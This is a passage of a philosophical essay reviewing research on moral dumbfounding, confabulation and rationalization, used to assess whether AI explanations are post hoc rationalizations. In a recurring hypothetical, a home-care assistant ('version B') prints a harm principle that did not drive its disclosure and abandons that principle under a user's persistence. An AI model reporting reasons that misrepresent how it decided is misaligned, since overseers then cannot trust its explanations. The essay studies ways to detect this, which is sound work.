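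Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from wrongness. They argue that someone who sincerely expects harm still has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from, and so isn't dumbfounded. That is correct, but it only addresses whether people have reasons. If a student expects Julie and Mark to suffer because she already thinks the act was wrong, she has a reason to disapprove, but that reason did not produce her verdict. Davidson's causal account of action draws the same distinction between having a reason and acting because of it.

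### Risk of harm as a reason

Someone might accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm and still condemn them for taking the risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare them to a drunk driver who gets home safely. People blame the driver because he could have killed someone, and pointing out that he didn't does not rebut that reason.

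Stanley and colleagues tested this idea with online participants and slightly altered stories. Their Julie and Mark are first cousins, and in a second story a woman called Jennifer cooks and eats a piece of human flesh. In the first experiment, 238 people rated how likely it was that each act could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong the act was. The two ratings tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

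In the next experiment, with 205 people, perceived risk correlated with wrongness at 0.61 and 0.57. These participants also rated their disgust, which predicted their moral judgments better, at 0.80 and 0.71. Another 200 people read four new stories about broken taboos, and perceived risk again correlated with wrongness, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.63. Because risk, disgust and wrongness all rise together, these correlations cannot show which of them drives the others.

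In the last experiment, Stanley and colleagues randomly divided 636 people into two groups. One group read about three ways the act could have caused harm but didn't, and the other read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. On a scale from 1 to 7, thinking about possible harm raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins' act and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer's. Both effects were small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation.

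So a reason can make a judgment of this kind harsher. But the people who read the neutral alternatives already rated both acts towards the "wrong" end of the scale, and the experiment doesn't show why. Risk may have contributed to their judgments too, or it may only strengthen a verdict that people would have reached without it. Descriptions of possible suffering may also arouse feelings, not just supply a reason. Since nobody challenged the participants' reasons, the experiments did not measure dumbfounding. Stanley and colleagues conclude only that dumbfounding is not good enough evidence that reasons play just a minor part in moral judgment, and their results support that.

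### Endorsing, articulating and applying a principle

The rationalist studies mostly relied on asking people whether they accepted a principle. *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) argues that accepting a principle is poor evidence of having used it. In its example, John suggests going for a swim and Pat says no, because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition is on, so the place will be crowded. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat accepts the crowd as a reason to stay away, but he had decided before John mentioned it.

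McHugh and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard for attributing a person's judgment to a principle. The person should do three things:

1. Endorse the principle, by accepting it when someone puts it to her.
2. Articulate it, by giving it as her reason without a prompt.
3. Apply it, by judging other cases as the principle requires.

McHugh and colleagues tested the first two parts on 110 people with an online questionnaire about Julie and Mark. The participants judged the act, explained their judgment in their own words and read counterarguments. They then chose whether to say that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. McHugh and colleagues counted people who chose the second answer as dumbfounded. The questionnaire also included Royzman and colleagues' questions about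 harm and norms.

Of the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with the act, 12 had endorsed at least one of the two principles supposed to explain why people condemn it. Royzman and colleagues' method would have classed these 12 as having a reason for a judgment they did not make.

Two further studies added the third part of the standard, consistent application. Participants said whether boxing and contact sports such as rugby are wrong, and rated the behaviour of two people who do something that could harm either of them. Someone who condemned Julie and Mark on the principle that any activity that may cause harm is wrong ought to condemn these activities too. Only one of the 111 people in the second study endorsed, articulated and consistently applied that principle.

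The table shows the number of dumbfounded people in each study after McHugh and colleagues excluded everyone whose judgment they could attribute to a principle. They excluded fewer people when they used stricter criteria for counting a judgment as principled. They tested consistent application only for the harm principle.

| | Nobody set aside | Set aside if they endorsed a principle | Set aside if they endorsed and articulated it | Set aside if they also applied the harm principle consistently |
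|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20 of 110 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 | Not tested |
| Study 2 | 21 of 111 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 61 | 10 of 73 |
| Study 3 | 88 of 502 | 9 of 84 | 52 of 294 | 69 of 345 |

In Study 1, none of the 14 people who endorsed neither principle was dumbfounded. The eight who count as dumbfounded under the stricter standard had all endorsed a principle, and they count only because they did not mention it when asked for their reason. A rationalist could reply that they had a reason but failed to put it into words. That reply doesn't work for the nine people in Study 3 who endorsed neither principle, condemned the act and admitted that they could give no reason. These nine were dumbfounded even by the rationalists' own test, and they made up 11% of those eligible, in a much larger sample than Royzman and colleagues had.

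Knowing which principles someone endorses still helps to predict her judgment, though it can't establish that those principles guided her. In Study 3, 93% of the people who did not choose "There is nothing wrong" had endorsed at least one of the principles, compared with 53% of those who did choose it.

The other two parts of the standard also have weaknesses. People may follow a principle that they can't state, so failing to state it does not prove that it had no influence. Being able to state a principle is weak evidence that it influenced the decision. Dana, who kept the extra change from the newspaper seller, could explain without any prompt that he owed her for the wet papers, whether or not that was why she kept the money.

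Applying a principle is harder to fake, but a tester has to identify the right principle. Hardly anyone believes that every activity with a risk of harm is wrong. Someone who believes instead that people shouldn't risk a close family relationship for fun could consistently condemn Julie and Mark and enjoy rugby. McHugh and colleagues show that the broad principle did not guide most people's judgments, but they acknowledge that their results leave room for narrower harm principles like the one about family relationships.

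The standard can be applied to the home-care assistant. Suppose an engineer asks both versions whether preventing serious harm can justify breaking a confidence, and both answer yes. Both also print the principle under their messages without being prompted. They therefore pass the tests of endorsing and articulating the principle, which are easy for any machine with a list of principles. Only the third test distinguishes them, because version B abandons the principle when the daughter asks once. The test is also easier to run on version A than on a person, because version A's principle has an exact threshold and the engineer doesn't have to guess what it covers.

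### Whether "it's just wrong" is a reason

How much dumbfounding researchers find depends partly on how they treat people who say "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". The original researchers took such remarks as a sign of dumbfounding, but Royzman and colleagues treat them as loosely worded appeals to a moral rule. In their interviews, six students at first made such remarks, and all six could expand on them when asked, for example by explaining that incest is inherently immoral and that this was a case of incest. In their surveys, people who made such remarks were more likely to hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When asked for a further reason, most of the people who held that view mentioned bad consequences for society or for people in general.

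McHugh and colleagues reply that stating an intuition isn't the same as giving a reason for it. But in their own studies they counted these remarks as appeals to the norm principle, which lowered their estimates of dumbfounding. Counting the people who made them as dumbfounded would have added 50 people in Study 3 and raised the dumbfounded share of the whole sample from 18% to 27%.

Both sides have a point, because "Incest is wrong" can mean two things. The speaker may be stating a rule that she holds and has applied to Julie and Mark, in which case it is her operative principle even if she has no idea what justifies it. Or she may be repeating her verdict on this one story in more general terms. To find out which, someone would have to ask her about other cases, as the third part of the standard requires.

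### How often dumbfounding occurs

Researchers have repeatedly found dumbfounding since they began to look for it more systematically. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews with four stories. People admitted to having no reason in 17% of responses and made unsupported declarations such as "it's just wrong" in another 9%. When the researchers moved the task to a computer, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample admitted to having no reason. Including unsupported declarations that people typed in their own words raised the rates to 32% and 24%.

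All of these participants came from Western countries or were recruited in much the same way as earlier samples. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried the task elsewhere, and again counted people as dumbfounded if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Among 42 students in China, between 17% and 31% were dumbfounded, depending on the story, and half were dumbfounded by at least one of four stories. Another 123 Chinese students read only a story about a researcher who eats meat from a dead body, and 38% were dumbfounded. Among 181 Indians, the rates ranged from 11% to 26%, and 49% were dumbfounded at least once. The last study had 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and replaced the stories about incest and cannibalism with less offensive ones. The rates ranged from 9% to 19%, and 39% were dumbfounded at least once.

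These samples were mostly students and graduates, so they provide little evidence about whole populations. McHugh and colleagues did not exclude anyone for endorsing, articulating or applying a principle, so the rates are best compared with the first column of the table above.

One result raises doubts about whether people who answer "I can't think of a reason" really have none. In the trolley story, a man pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. An obvious reason for calling this wrong is that he killed someone. Yet 26% of the Indian sample said it was wrong but that they could think of no reason, a higher rate than for any other story. They had just read several counterarguments, and many of them probably meant that they had no reason they could still defend. McHugh and colleagues say that some people may choose this answer because they lack confidence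 in their reasons, though they think the wording makes it a fair measure. If the doubt is justified, even the modest rates in these studies include some people who had reasons.

A confirmed case of dumbfounding could still have a different explanation from Haidt's. In seven experiments for a thesis, McHugh tested two other explanations, one of which treats dumbfounding as a conflict between intuition and deliberate reasoning, and found only weak evidence for either. McHugh and colleagues now favour the idea that people learn to classify some acts as wrong through repeated experience, much as they learn other categories. Because people seldom discuss taboos, they can become very good at recognising a violation without considering what is wrong with it.

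### Missing reasons and invented reasons

Dumbfounding is real, but the best later studies find it in a minority of people for any one story, and the original interviews gave no way to distinguish people who had no reasons from people who had stopped giving them. It also supports the objection to AI explanations less than it first appears to, because post hoc rationalization requires someone to present a principle as the reason for her verdict, and a dumbfounded person presents none. She admits that she has run out of reasons, which is more candid than anything version B prints. A comparable AI assistant would disclose the refusals and then report that no principle supported the disclosure.

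The reasons people give before they run out are more relevant. Students in the original interviews mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, even though the story said the siblings had used contraception. Haidt thinks the students had already made up their minds and were looking for support. Royzman and colleagues would say that people find it hard to believe incest is safe. The interviews can't show which reading is right, because nobody knew what had produced the students' judgments. Evidence that people invent reasons has to come from experiments in which the researcher controls the real cause of a choice and can compare it with the reason the person gives.

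## Evidence that people invent reasons for their choices

Psychologists have two ways to check whether a stated reason led to a choice. They can change a detail for half of the participants to influence what they choose, then ask people why they chose as they did. They can also trick people into explaining a choice they never made, so the reason they give can't have led to it. Both methods bear on the objection to AI explanations more directly than moral dumbfounding does, because the participants give reasons instead of running out of them.

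### Causes that people fail to report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for a reason. When he asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

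A more elaborate experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in the same article, suggests where such reasons come from. Participants read a long application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during her interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders who never saw the application predicted how much such facts would influence their own ratings.

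The table shows how strongly the participants' reports correlated with the real effects of the five facts and with the outsiders' predictions. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Quality rated | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
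| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

For three of the four qualities, participants had almost no idea what had influenced them, yet their answers closely matched those of people who were only guessing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly have caused such a decision, as an outsider would, rather than remembering how they decided. Version B of the home-care assistant chooses its principles in much the same way.

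This method sometimes gives the right answer. Most people know that a good academic record makes someone seem intelligent, so participants were right about what influenced their intelligence ratings, and the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Premise 3 of the objection, that a principle chosen because it fits a verdict does not identify what produced that verdict, is therefore weakest when the real cause is also the obvious one.

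Each correlation in the experiment rests on only five facts, so the exact figures are unreliable, and average effects can't show which participants were wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

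The stocking study has attracted the most criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and moved on to the next pair whenever it seemed as good as the last. Position would then matter only because it fixed the order of comparison. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection misjudge what it is supposed to reveal, which is the process of deciding, not its psychological causes.

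This is a good defence of the shoppers' failure to mention position, but not of the reason they gave. In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, the philosopher Louise Antony accepts their account of the comparison but asks why the shoppers didn't report it and instead insisted that the pair they chose was of superior quality. She answers that a choice between identical things practically invites people to make something up.

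### Split-brain patients and the interpreter

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In these "split-brain" patients, a researcher can show a picture to only one half of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech. It also receives what appears on the right side of the visual field and controls the right hand.

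In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow was the obvious reason for choosing the shovel, but his left hemisphere, which was doing the speaking, hadn't seen it.

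Gazzaniga proposed that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constructs explanations for whatever the person does or feels. In another test, the researchers flashed an instruction to a patient's right hemisphere, telling him to walk. The patient got up and explained that he was going to get a Coke.

P.S. saw his own hand on the shovel, knew about the claw, and gave a reason that connected them, without presenting it as a guess. This is a very clear case of confabulation, but it comes from a very small group of patients with a history of severe epilepsy and major brain surgery. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain also lacked the one fact it needed to explain the choice. In most people, that fact would have crossed the corpus callosum. His answer therefore shows that a person can invent a fluent reason without noticing, but not how often other people do so.

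In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could say where an object had appeared, or point to the place with either hand, regardless of which side of the visual field it was on. This counts against the idea that split-brain patients have a completely divided consciousness, but it doesn't give a better explanation of why P.S. talked about a chicken shed.

### Disgust on a hypnotic cue

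In the experiments described so far, people explained choices with no moral content. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tried to influence moral judgments through hypnosis. They hypnotized 64 highly suggestible people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, "take" for some groups and "often" for the others, and to forget this instruction until they heard a cue. Participants then read six stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one story, a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed", depending on the version.

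Forty-five people forgot the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100 for wrongness, they rated stories containing their word 73.9 on average and the other stories 64.7. In a second experiment, with 63 people who forgot the instruction, the averages were 73.4 and 69.6, a difference that was statistically significant on one test but not on another.

The second experiment included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions and picks topics that will appeal to both professors and students. The average wrongness rating for Dan's behaviour was 2.7 when the story didn't contain the participants' word and 14.0 when it did. One participant explained that Dan seemed to be "up to something", and another thought him a "popularity-seeking snob". Several gave up looking for a reason and just called him weird or disgusting, which is closer to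 dumbfounding.

Those first two participants gave Dan a bad motive that the story never mentions, rather than citing a moral principle. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes a family of theories in which people commonly decide early that someone is bad, and that decision then shapes what they believe about the person's intentions. An invented motive is hard to detect because it would justify disapproval if Dan really had it.

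However, an average of 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong", and Wheatley and Haidt quote such remarks without counting them. In the other stories, the disgust mostly strengthened a verdict people would have reached anyway. The bribery story scored 78.7 without the hypnotic word and 91.3 with it. A participant who said she condemned the congressman for corruption was therefore giving the main reason, even if she didn't know why her rating had risen to 91.

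Later research has also cast doubt on the effect of disgust on moral judgment. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies in which researchers had induced disgust unrelated to the act that people were judging. The average effect was very small, and it disappeared after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that feelings drive moral verdicts in general. The remarks about Dan are still examples of people inventing reasons, but there are only a handful of them.

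### Defending an answer one never gave

In studies of choice blindness, the researcher secretly swaps a person's answer for a different one and asks her to explain it as her own. This avoids the difficulty of showing that some hidden influence had an effect. Earlier experiments used choices of jam and tea, and Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*.

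In a park in Sweden, 160 passers-by each rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Of these, 81 rated general principles, such as that an action can be morally permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated statements about concrete issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

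The two-page questionnaire was on a clipboard. Some statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over statements that meant the opposite. When a participant folded the first page behind the clipboard, stronger glue on the back pulled the slip off. When she turned back to the first page, her marks were unchanged, but two of the statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

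The experimenter then asked the participant to read three of her answers aloud, including the two altered ones, and to explain them. After each, he checked that she had understood the opinion she had apparently given by asking, "so you do agree that…?" At the end he revealed the trick in stages and gave her several chances to say that something had seemed wrong.

The table shows how many of the altered answers people noticed. It leaves out answers at the neutral midpoint, which the trick couldn't reverse.

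| | Noticed at once | Reported only afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Concrete issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Participants who noticed an altered answer nearly always thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two altered answers.

People were more likely to notice a change the further their answer was from the midpoint, but they still missed about 31% of the changes to answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at noticing. Among politically active people, those asked about concrete issues noticed more of the changes than those asked about principles.

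Hall and colleagues also examined how people defended the altered answers. Three raters, who didn't know which answers were altered, read the transcripts and judged which position each speaker supported. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

The raters also estimated from each explanation how strongly the speaker agreed with the statement. Their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the speaker's rating for genuine answers, and at 0.71 with the reversed rating for altered answers that the speaker had accepted. So the reasons people gave for opinions they had never expressed fitted those opinions at least as well as their other reasons fitted their real ones. Someone reading the transcripts could not use this fit to tell which opinions were real.

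Carelessness does not explain these results well. If people had marked the survey almost at random, they would have argued against their genuine answers about as often as for them, but they mostly argued for them. Several other explanations are possible, however. Surveillance has benefits and drawbacks, and a thoughtful person might believe in both. When the form shows that she favoured it, she can mention benefits that she sincerely accepts, although they didn't lead her to her original answer. She also has good evidence that the answer is hers, since it is in her own pen on her own form.

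Whether she was confabulating also depends on how she understood the request to explain her rating. She was confabulating if she thought she was being asked what had led her to it, but only offering a justification if she thought she was being asked to defend the position. There is no way to tell from the study which request she was answering. People seldom distinguish the two in ordinary conversation, which is part of why rationalization is so easy.

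Hall and colleagues point out a difficulty with taking these results as support for Haidt's view that intuition comes first and reasons follow. If people had strong gut feelings about these questions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong when they read them aloud. Many people noticed nothing, which suggests that some opinions had no firm intuition behind them. The recorded answer seems to have determined which reasons people gave.

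### When verdicts choose the principle

Participants in the park were mostly defending an opinion, whereas the objection to AI explanations is that the verdict on a particular case determines which general principle is cited to justify it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found something close to this among professional philosophers, who had been a notable gap in the research. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that some philosophers had argued that findings about untrained people are weak evidence about the judgments of experts.

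The experiment used two well-known cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Most people think pushing the man is wrong, whichever case they read first. People who read Switch first tend to accept diverting the boxcar, but those who read Push first and condemn pushing the man tend to condemn diverting the boxcar too.

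The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments as much as anyone else's. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that 54% of philosophers rated Switch and Push as morally equivalent when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first.

At the end of the questionnaire, participants read a version of the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause a death as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers have traditionally used the doctrine to justify treating Push and Switch differently, because the heavy man's body stops the boxcar, while the death on the side-track helps nobody. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had seen Switch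 first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of another pair of cases, about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

All the philosophers had read the same cases before they answered this question. The order of the cases had apparently changed their verdicts, and some then accepted whichever principle suited those verdicts. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophical skill in cases like these shows less in applying principles consistently than in choosing principles to rationalize verdicts. In version B, the daughter's persistence corresponds to the order of the cases.

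Looking for a reason after making a judgement can also be described as a respectable method. Moral philosophers often start from verdicts on cases and look for a principle that would account for them, and a commenter accused Schwitzgebel of treating the proper method of ethics as a fallacy. But in this method, the principle can also correct the verdict. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe people who judged it worse to push someone in front of a train than to drop him there by flipping a switch. When these people recognised that the use of physical force had influenced them, they often rejected it as morally irrelevant. One admitted to having been "fooled" by the apparent passivity of using the switch.

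Schwitzgebel replies to the commenter that a person may well reach a true principle by rationalizing. He is troubled instead that the philosophers' principles shifted with a factor none of them would accept as relevant. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't quite show that they invented reasons for their verdicts, because they were asked only whether they accepted the doctrine, not whether it was the reason for their verdicts.

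A larger follow-up also failed to reproduce the main result. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with degrees in other subjects. Some read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The order of the cases again affected verdicts, even among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had stable opinions about them. Making people pause and reflect did not reduce the effect. But philosophers accepted the double effect doctrine at similar rates in both orders, 59% after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second.

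Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the new questionnaire put unrelated cases between the boxcars and the question about the doctrine, and that only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original. They did find that the choice of cases affected answers about a different principle, whether harming someone face to face is better or worse. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. So there is good evidence that irrelevant factors influence philosophers' verdicts, and mixed evidence that the verdicts then influence their principles.

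### From odd cases to ordinary reasons

Antony thinks that experiments like the one with the stockings can't tell us much about everyday explanations. Someone who tested colour vision in near darkness would conclude that people are terrible at judging colours. She thinks it is a similar mistake to ask people to explain a choice between identical stockings, because they have no reason for introspection to find. She says the same about hard moral cases, in which people may have reasons that don't settle what to do. Introspection might still be very reliable when people do act for a reason.

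Her argument applies well to the stockings and to P.S., whose left hemisphere had never seen the snow. It is less convincing against an older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third of them mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had mattered.

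These people had a real cause to report and reported a more plausible one. But the swinging cord was only a prompt, and people may be better at noticing considerations that they weigh. The choice blindness study falls between these two cases. Its participants presumably had reasons for their original answers, but the trick made them explain different answers. They still caught close to half of the changes, despite the professional illusion.

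The best evidence for Antony's side comes from choices in which people have several real considerations to compare. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reported five studies of decisions like choosing a home to rent, where the options differ in several ways. They used computer models to infer from people's choices how they had made them, then compared the results with people's own accounts. Accuracy varied a good deal, but many people were highly accurate. Participants were also more accurate than informed observers, unlike those in the study of the job applicant.

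Morris and colleagues give Langley some support, since his microwave buyer made the kind of decision they studied. In his other example, the drive to hospital, the real reason would be obvious. People's explanations of their choices are much less trustworthy when the choice was influenced by something they would never think to mention, such as which of two cases they read first.

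## Whether a principle can guide a decision without being consulted

Premise 1 of the objection is that the learned component settles the verdict without the principle. An engineer can't confirm this just by seeing that the rule layer runs only after the component has decided, because a principle can affect a decision without being consulted. A driver who learned years ago to stop at red lights brakes without thinking about the traffic code, but if the code had required people to stop at blue lights, she would brake for those.

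In a hypothetical version C of the home-care assistant, the developers used the written harm rule to label 10,000 past cases, marking each "disclose" if the chance of serious harm was at least 0.6 and "keep quiet" otherwise. They then trained a component on those labels. The component now decides alone, and the rule layer prints "prevent serious harm" after each disclosure. Events happen in the same order as in version B, where the daughter's second request triggers the disclosure. But if version C's component has learned what its developers wanted, it discloses when the chance of serious harm is 0.7 and not when it is 0.3, however often the daughter asks.

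Preventing harm is then a trained-in principle. The developers used it to shape the component, which may follow it without consulting it. When the engineer deleted "prevent serious harm" from version B's list, the assistant kept disclosing, which suggested that the principle had no effect on its decision. Version C would also keep disclosing after that deletion, but its component never reads the list, so this test for rationalization wouldn't show whether the principle matters. To find out, she has to change the facts of the case or retrain the component on labels from a different rule.

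### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In "Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory" (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. It is guided by the rule only if the rule helps to cause it, and Quine added that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. Kepler's laws describe a planet's orbit but don't guide the planet, whereas a tourist who reads a sign and keeps left is guided by the rule on the sign.

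Quine questioned Noam Chomsky's idea that speakers unconsciously follow rules of grammar. Two sets of rules can pick out exactly the same English sentences, so both fit everything speakers say. Quine asked what would make one set the grammar speakers really follow if they can state neither. Chomsky thought this was the ordinary scientific problem of choosing between theories that fit the same data, and that further evidence, such as how children learn to speak, could favour one set.

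Even version B can state its principle, so the causal part of Quine's distinction is the useful part for machines, along with his worry about rival rules. Suppose a nurse had flagged the files of exactly those patients in the 10,000 training cases whose chance of harm was at least 0.6. A component would get every training case right whether it had learned to disclose in response to the flag or to the risk.

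Unlike Quine's two grammars, these two rules give different answers in some new cases, such as a patient at 0.7 whom no nurse has visited or a patient at 0.3 with an old flag that nobody removed. The engineer can find out which rule the component follows by testing it on such cases. Until she does, its 10,000 correct answers show only that its behaviour fits the harm rule.

### The comparison with grammar

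English speakers say "a big red balloon" and notice at once that "a red big balloon" sounds odd, though few could state the rule about adjective order. John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people's sense of justice might work similarly. The legal scholar John Mikhail developed this suggestion into a detailed theory, in which people unconsciously analyse an act into its causes, intentions and effects, and then apply principles, such as a prohibition on intentional battery, to the result.

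The philosopher Susan Dwyer also defended the comparison, and in 2009 she used it to explain moral dumbfounding. Someone who can't say why an act is wrong may still be relying on a moral principle, just as someone who can't say what is wrong with "a red big balloon" is still relying on a rule of English.

The comparison counts against premise 1, but it gives little reason to think that people cite the principles they actually use. A speaker who follows the rule about adjectives may explain it completely wrongly when asked. To check a cited principle, researchers have to infer the one people use from a pattern of their judgments, then compare the two.

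### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, made this comparison for three principles:

- **Action:** it is worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act.
- **Intention:** as the doctrine of the double effect holds, it is worse to cause harm as a means than as a side effect.
- **Contact:** it is worse to harm someone by touching him than without touching him.

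The study used 18 pairs of dilemmas, six for each principle, and only the relevant factor differed within each pair. In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Three other dilemmas each differ from Evan's in one factor. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, which tests the action principle. Frank pushes the man by hand, which tests the contact principle. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it, which tests the intention principle.

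On a website, 332 people rated what each character did from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. In the remaining pair they differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The differences ranged from 0.10 to 1.69 points.

Each participant then saw up to five pairs again, side by side, and explained why she had rated one dilemma as more permissible than the other. The researchers asked only about pairs where her ratings matched what one of the principles predicts. They discarded 65 explanations, mostly because of misunderstandings, and classified the remaining 526. They counted an explanation as adequate if it gave a factual difference between the two dilemmas that could account for the participant's ratings. In 95% of adequate explanations, this was the difference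 the researchers were testing, though it didn't have to be.

| What people did when asked to explain | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an adequate explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a principle that didn't account for their ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Said they were unsure or couldn't explain | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the two dilemmas differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
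| Added facts to the story or said they had answered by mistake | 10% | 32% | 29% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one explanation could fall into several categories.

So in the same group of people, tested with the same method, most of those who followed the action principle could state it, but most of those who followed the intention principle couldn't, even though their ratings changed when the researchers changed a harm from a side effect into a means. The intention pairs tended to produce smaller differences in ratings, which might have given people less to explain, but people were still less able to state the intention principle after Cushman and colleagues adjusted for this.

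Most people could state the contact principle, but some of them, including the participant who felt "fooled" by a lever, then rejected it. Cushman and colleagues doubt that anyone would deliberately apply a rule and disown it a few minutes later. They think it more likely that people followed the principle without realising, worked out what it was when they saw the two dilemmas together, and didn't like it. Speakers of English rarely react to a rule of grammar this way, so the comparison between morality and language seems to fail here.

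Some participants also seem to have invented explanations. If everyone who said they had clicked the wrong button or assumed an extra fact was reporting a real error, such reports should have been equally common for each principle. Participants gave them after 9% of the intention and contact pairs they judged, but only 5% of the action pairs.

Cushman and colleagues point out that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. A person who correctly cites the action principle may have reasoned from it at the time, followed it automatically, or worked it out only when someone asked.

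### A larger test of the double effect

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied the intention principle in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, using a larger sample of about 5,000 visitors to the same website. Some read about Denise, who turns a runaway train away from five people and towards one, and 89% of them thought her action permissible. Only 11% thought it permissible for a man to shove someone in front of the train.

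Those two cases differ in several ways, including physical contact, so the researchers wrote another pair. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that diverts a train towards one man and saves five. In Ned's case hitting the man is the means of saving the others, while in Oscar's it is a side effect. Here 56% thought Ned's action was permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was. The pattern was similar in every group large enough to test, whatever people's age, sex, religion or education.

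The researchers then asked 597 people to explain their different verdicts on Denise and the man who shoves, and set aside 267 responses that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Of the remaining 330 explanations, 70% contained no factual difference between the cases that could account for the verdicts. Many people just said that saving five lives mattered most in one case and that killing was wrong in the other. People who had read moral philosophy gave similar verdicts to those who hadn't, but 41% of them gave an adequate explanation, compared with 27% of the others.

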